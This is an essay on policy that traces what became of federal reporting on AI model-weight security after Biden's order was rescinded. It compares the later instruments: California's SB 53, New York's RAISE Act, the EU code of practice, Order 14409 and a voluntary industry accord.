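The January 23 order's practical effect was to have three White House advisers review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct Trump's policy of American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "consistent with applicable law". If they couldn't finish immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

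The law firm Mintz (2025) wrote that the rescission had left the status of existing and pending requirements uncertain, and that the second order provided clarity. That order clarified the procedure, but companies still had to wait to learn what would happen to each requirement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies after the January 20 order. No published result of the review seems to mention the 2024 survey or the quarterly reporting rule.

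### What ended and what survived

Section 4.2(a) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report "on an ongoing basis", and it ended as soon as Trump signed the rescission. The effect on companies was limited because an instruction to an agency does not by itself bind them. BIS had imposed one duty on them, to answer the January 2024 survey, and would have imposed a continuing one through the quarterly rule. As far as the public record shows, no developer owed BIS a regular report on the day of the rescission, almost 15 months after Biden gave the instruction.

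A company that had ignored the survey would still have been legally liable in theory, because BIS had sent it under section 705 and Part 702, which Trump did not revoke. The new administration seems very unlikely to have gone to court over the survey, and no company is known to have ignored it.

The rescission removed part of the proposed rule's legal basis, and the rule has been dormant since. The copy in the AGORA policy archive cites three authorities: the Defense Production Act, Obama's 2012 order delegating powers under it, and Biden's AI order. Trump rescinded only the last. BIS could in principle have proposed a similar rule using the other two, but in the Federal Register it had relied on Biden's order to explain why companies should report continually. Without that order, BIS would have had to make its own argument that an industry study could continue indefinitely, which was already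 the weakest part of its legal position.

The answers BIS had already collected should have remained confidential, because Congress protected them in section 705(d) and there is no public sign that officials have used its national defense exception. BIS presumably still has the answers, since neither of Trump's orders required it to return or destroy them, and federal records law generally prevents an agency from destroying its files on its own initiative. The answers describe the companies in early 2024 and have become less useful to officials with each new model and datacenter. They might still help a thief, because a company's access controls and contractors can stay the same for years.

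Trump also left the underlying power intact. Executive Order 14148 contains a standard clause preserving "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", and it does not revoke Obama's delegation. As long as section 705 remains in force, BIS can therefore send AI developers a new survey about their weights without another executive order, though the president has not instructed it to do so since January 2025.

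### Why a signature was enough

An executive order is a president's instruction to executive branch officials, so the next president can withdraw it by signing another, without giving notice, inviting comments or giving reasons. The survey did not delay the rescission, because companies had to answer it only once and there was no continuing requirement to repeal.

A final rule would have taken longer to remove, because an agency normally has to propose the repeal, consider public comments and justify the change. The Biden administration's framework for AI exports, often called the AI Diffusion Rule, is an example of how messy this process can be. BIS published it on January 15, 2025, five days before the rescission. It required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government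 for Congress.

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. That September, Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS had been aiming to publish a replacement in August. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reviewed its status in mid-2026, but BIS was not enforcing it. In May 2026, GAO concluded that the press release announcing the rescission was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress before they take effect.

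The same episode suggests that a final reporting rule would have given weight security less protection than its supporters might hope. An administration that dislikes a rule can stop enforcing it long before repealing it. The quarterly rule would have been especially easy to neglect because BIS had set itself no deadline for sending companies its questions about weights. Officials could have received the companies' notices and never sent the questions.

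If BIS had finished its rule in late 2024, Republicans in Congress could also have overturned it in 2025 under the Congressional Review Act. The Act lets a new Congress overturn rules from the last months of the previous one by a simple majority in each house, with the president's signature. The agency may not then reissue a rule in substantially the same form, so BIS would have needed a new law to try again, which might have left it worse off than it is now.

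A statute would have been the most durable option, because repealing one takes another act of Congress. A president could still decline to enforce it, but a company that stopped reporting would risk enforcement by a later administration. Ami Fields-Meyer, a former White House adviser who worked on Biden's order, told TIME in July 2024 that federal legislation "would bring a lot more stability to AI policy". More than 80 AI bills were before Congress at the time, but TIME wrote that any of them was unlikely to become law soon.

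### The October 2024 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, also dealt with the theft of AI technology and outlasted the executive order by more than 16 months. Biden issued it to fulfill a request in section 4.8 of the order. Trump's revocation of the order did not automatically cancel the memorandum, because a president can direct national security agencies without an earlier order asking him to. Trump also left the memorandum off his January 20 list of rescissions. He told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days, by March 6, 2025, which ones to rescind.

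In the memorandum, Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances, including through insiders and cyber espionage. He gave agencies several tasks:

- Intelligence officials had to improve how they identified foreign threats to the AI industry.
- Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise critical points in the AI supply chain, and were then to reduce those risks.
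- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to "critical technical artifacts". Biden used this term for things that would make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate, obtain or use, a description that fits model weights well.

The investment review came closest to the order's custody reporting requirements, but it applied only when a foreign investor was involved. The memorandum's other provisions on protecting AI companies directed the government to study threats and offer help. Because the memorandum did not require developers to report where their weights were or how they guarded them, and its arrangements for testing models were voluntary, it could not have replaced clause B even if the new administration had carried it out in full.

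Trump replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, three days after signing his order on voluntary early access to models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees and improve datacenter security. The memorandum specifically mentions malicious distillation, in which someone copies some of the abilities of another company's model by training a new model on its outputs, without obtaining its weights.

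Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as directing agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries. This describes its aim fairly, but a developer can refuse the agencies' help. Like NSM-25, the memorandum provides for a classified annex, which could contain more about model weights.

Trump was firmer about models the government relies on. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable such a system or materially change it without federal approval. To do this, they will probably have to ask suppliers who controls the model and where it runs. These questions concern custody, but agencies must ask them as customers, so the duty doesn't extend to models the government has no plans to use.

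### Relief from a burden or loss of information

Most of the people who debated the rescission were talking about the whole order, and their arguments fit the questions about weights unevenly.

Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order led officials to create "new, complex burdens on small businesses and innovators". This describes section 4.2(a) poorly, since no small business was about to pay to train a model with 10^26 operations. The rescission did spare larger companies some work, but only future work, because the quarterly rule had not taken effect.

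The objection about legality deserves more weight. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a fellow at that free-market think tank, says the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". Mehra had argued more specifically that Congress never authorized section 4.2(a), though she wrote just before the rescission and was unsure whether Trump would revoke all or only part of the order. Section 705 probably covers the survey. If so, Biden was using a law Congress had passed, and Thierer's criticism applies better to the quarterly rule. The rescission ended this dispute without resolving it, and a future president could reissue the same instruction as quickly as Trump withdrew it.

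Critics of the rescission spoke just as generally. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told TIME that scrapping the order would "feel like going back to ground zero", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute worried that it would disappear before it had a lasting effect. Fields-Meyer said Americans should be concerned if Trump's campaign considered the order's "rigorous national security safeguards" radical. "Rigorous" is too strong a word for the safeguards on weights, because Biden had set no minimum standard for protecting them. None of the three critics mentioned weights in the remarks TIME quoted.

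The argument that the government lost something important on weight security comes mainly from the Commerce Department. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security called the information it wanted to collect "vital" for ensuring that models could withstand cyberattacks and that adversaries had little chance to misuse them. Section 4.2(a) was the only program that compelled developers in general to describe how they protected their weights. TIME suggested that the rescission might not affect national security immediately, because most leading companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share information about safety tests with governments. However, safety test results do not show who has copies of a model.

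The practical loss in January 2025 was modest. BIS had one set of answers, which was a year old, and officials had announced no decision based on them. The loss grew as developers began to release models above the threshold, starting with Grok-3 the following month.

On weights alone, the case against the rescission seems stronger, because Trump could have met most of the objections without giving up the information. He could have revoked the rest of the order and told BIS to keep asking about theft by foreign adversaries, a use of the Act that Mehra herself thought courts would probably accept. This would also have suited his own policy, which the Congressional Research Service sees as shifting from AI safety toward protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks. The review he set up in June 2026 is voluntary, and the Service warns that it could leave gaps if major developers decline to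 take part.

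## Rules since 2025 that ask about weight security

Clause B of Biden's order required AI developers to tell the federal government who owned and held their model weights and how they protected them. No American law now requires this. California requires large developers to publish some information about how they protect their weights, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union asks for more than either state. President Trump's program for advanced models is voluntary, and nothing public shows that it covers how developers protect their weights.

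The table compares five later instruments with Biden's order.

| Instrument | Who holds the weights? | How does the company protect them? | Compulsory? | Who sees the answer? | Must the company report a theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, section 4.2(a) (rescinded) | Yes | Yes | Yes | BIS, in confidence | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule (not enforced) | Only for transfers abroad | Only for copies abroad | Yes, on paper | BIS | No general duty |
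| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes | The public, with redactions | Only if death or injury results |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | The public, with redactions | Apparently only if death or injury results |
| EU code of practice | Partly, through an internal register | Yes | Signing is optional, but the law behind it is binding | The EU's AI Office | Yes, if the breach is serious |
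| Order 14409 | No | No public sign of it | No | Federal agencies | No |

### The Diffusion Rule and the letter to Anthropic

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned in May 2025, created an export-control category for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Sending these weights abroad required a license unless an exception applied, and BIS set security conditions for storing them overseas.

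A license application names the recipient, so BIS would have learned who was going to hold a copy in another country, but nothing about copies that stayed in the United States. A developer that kept all its weights there would have had no reason to apply, however badly it guarded them. A spy who took those weights out of the country would have broken the rule, but the developer would have had no general duty to report the theft to BIS.

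BIS can also control exports of a particular model by writing to the company, without issuing a general rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

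Mills's claim that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights is doubtful. The Diffusion Rule already had a category for weights, though BIS never enforced it, and the customers who lost access in June were using hosted models and had no copies of the weights. The restriction on employees came closer to controlling custody of the weights, because some employees may have been able to reach them, but neither account mentions any demand that Anthropic explain how it guarded the weights.

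BIS may again issue a general rule on weights. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in June 2026 that it expected the agency to replace the Diffusion Rule.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations but counts later fine-tuning toward the total, which BIS's proposed rule had left unclear. Only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must describe their weight security.

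Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and must review it at least once a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the required contents, which include how the company secures unreleased model weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording covers theft and tampering by outsiders or insiders but not custody, so a developer need not say which cloud providers or business partners hold copies.

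This improves on the voluntary commitments of 2023, since Wang and colleagues had found no adequate public evidence on weight security for most of the signatories. Signatories that count as large developers under SB 53 must now publish an account of their practices, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow them. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, a protection several commenters had wanted from BIS.

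However, the account is public, and SB 53 lets companies redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must keep the unredacted version for five years, but they do not routinely send it to the state. A developer could therefore comply with a few general paragraphs about access controls and encryption, and state officials would know little more than the public. Under Biden's order, by contrast, BIS could ask for sensitive detail, but outsiders never learned whether it had received any.

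The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include accessing, modifying or exfiltrating (copying out) a frontier model's weights without authorization, but only if this results in death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

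A foreign intelligence service that copied a model would probably keep quiet about it. If someone later used the copy to hurt people, the developer might never connect the injury to the theft, and by then it would be too late for an early warning to help. The injury condition spares developers from reporting minor intrusions, but the legislature could have done that by limiting the duty to confirmed or suspected copying of complete weights, which is rare and serious enough to report whether or not anyone has been hurt.

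### New York's RAISE Act

New York's original bill treated weight theft more seriously. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, written before the legislature amended the act, developers would have had to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. Such incidents included events that raised the risk of critical harm, such as unauthorized disclosure of a model's weights, even if no harm had occurred.

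Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York.

The amendment brought the act close to California's, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests. Large developers will have to publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. New York kept its 72-hour deadline but appears to have adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the condition about death or injury. If so, the deadline will not apply to most of the thefts it would have covered before the amendment.

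Suppose an intruder copies a developer's weights on March 1, 2027, the company finds out the same day, and nobody is hurt. New York's original text would have required the company to tell the state by March 4. Under the amended act and California's SB 53, the company apparently has no duty to tell either state.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce parts of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for years, so it may be better placed than an emergency services office to notice when a company's account of its security lacks substance.

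### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the most detailed provisions on weights of any instrument in the table. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. Article 55 of the act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. Providers that do not sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show in another way that they meet these duties.

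The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B would both be above 10^25. The act applies to American developers that put their models on the European market.

Signatories promise to protect unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders. The measures include encrypting the files, restricting and monitoring access, and keeping a secure internal register of every device and location where the weights are stored. This register is the closest any later instrument comes to the order's requirement to report possession of weights. It stays inside the company, though the Commission can request information under the act. Signatories describe their security measures in a confidential report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these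 models.

The code also requires a signatory to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches expressly include copying of the weights. In the March 2027 example, the company would have to report by March 6, even if no one had been injured.

The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, on the reasoning that a thief gains little from stealing such a model. The exemption is sensible, but it makes a developer's duties depend partly on what its competitors publish.

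The AI Office will hold a central file on companies' defenses, so it faces the same storage problem that commenters raised about BIS. The AI Act requires officials to keep the information confidential and to protect it. Under the act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these providers began in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how closely it will check what they report.

If American developers already write these reports for the European Commission, sending similar ones to the US government would take little extra work. This weakens the trade associations' complaint about burden, at least for companies that sell in Europe. It also means that the US government, oddly, has less right than the Commission to ask American companies how they protect their weights.

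### Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Less than two weeks earlier he had declined to sign a very similar version, which would have given the government 90 days with a new model instead of 30, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The White House text sets up a review in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities.
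2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early.

The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer concerns permission to build or release a model and does not affect the president's power to demand information from companies, as Wilson Sonsini has told its clients.

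The order never mentions model weights. It declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but assigns developers no task under that policy. It also makes the government's early access subject to appropriate cybersecurity and insider-threat protections. That condition seems intended to protect the model while officials examine it, and it does not cover the developer's own security.

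The review might give the government custody of a copy of the weights. Wilson Sonsini reads the order as giving the government a pre-release copy of the model, but the text refers only to "access", which developers could provide through their own service without handing over the weights. If agencies do receive copies, thieves could steal the weights from the government as well as from the developer. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming, but it does not mention questions about weight storage.

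The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the framework for these reviews. On August 3 the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The next day officials met representatives of more than ten companies to discuss it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, by 高 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that officials showed the details only to those companies and that the framework covered only closed models. It was still unclear whether the text was final, because the participants were discussing another meeting.

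A review limited to closed models would have been a natural place to ask about weight security, because those models' weights are still secret. No public evidence shows that officials did so. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the framework. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

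The published accounts describe tests of what models can do, and a developer could pass all of them with its weights on a poorly secured server. The agencies may well ask about security in private, because officials who help decide who gets early access to a model that is good at hacking have an obvious reason to find out whether the developer can keep it from everyone else.

Calling the program voluntary may understate the pressure on companies. Conner's full title describes a "de facto" licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic makes this believable. But informal pressure is a poor substitute for a reporting rule, because it depends on officials already being worried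 about a particular model and gives Congress no published list of questions to check the answers against.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies should set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The controls cover what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.

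None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a promise to protect weights. This makes the accord weaker on weight security than the July 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to limit access and watch for insider threats. An external auditor could choose to examine weight security, but would report to the company's board and not to the government. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that officials announced no means of enforcement. But the accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

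Some general federal rules could still require companies to report a theft of weights. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires companies listed on a stock exchange to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A 2022 law directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to make companies in critical sectors report substantial incidents within 72 hours. Whether that applies to a particular AI developer depends on how CISA defines the companies covered. Neither measure was written with weights in mind, and neither gives the government an overview of a company's defenses before an incident.

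### Whether federal law could displace the state rules

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from some states. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. Canceling a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it alone.

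The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and Colorado replaced its AI act with a narrower one in May 2026. No comparable federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have been reported. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft from June would temporarily override certain state AI laws, but Duball described Congress as deadlocked at the end of September. SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore appear to stand as of early December 2026.

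States could also let a federal standard replace some of their rules. Davis Polk notes that New York's new office may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative for incident reporting, and SB 53 has a similar provision. A federal standard would improve on the state rules if it covered weight theft that causes no injury. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, no American rule would require developers to describe their weight security.

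### Proposals for compulsory reporting

Several recent proposals would require developers to give the federal government information, though mostly about subjects other than weight security. On September 18, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. Mills reports that it would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so that the agency could test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Access would be compulsory, unlike under Order 14409, but the tests would again be of capabilities.

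The discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also outlines transparency requirements and security testing for frontier models. Obernolte's role in the draft suggests that when he questioned Raimondo in 2024, he objected more to which law was used than to federal oversight itself. None of these bills had reached a floor vote by September 20.

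In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal would revive compulsory disclosure of how companies train their models, which clause A of Biden's order had covered in general terms, but it does not address custody of the weights.

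In the argument most directly relevant to weights, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". Their article, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, appeared on the legal site Just Security on November 30, 2026. Biden's order set no minimum standard and stopped well short of what they propose.

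A president could accept the thesis without restoring compulsory reporting, and offer only the kind of voluntary help already in Trump's June memorandum. But it is hard to see how the government could take responsibility for the laboratories' security without knowing how secure they are, and the companies with the weakest defenses have the least reason to volunteer that information. The proposals are also addressed to the president, who would not need a new law to require it as long as section 705 remains in force.
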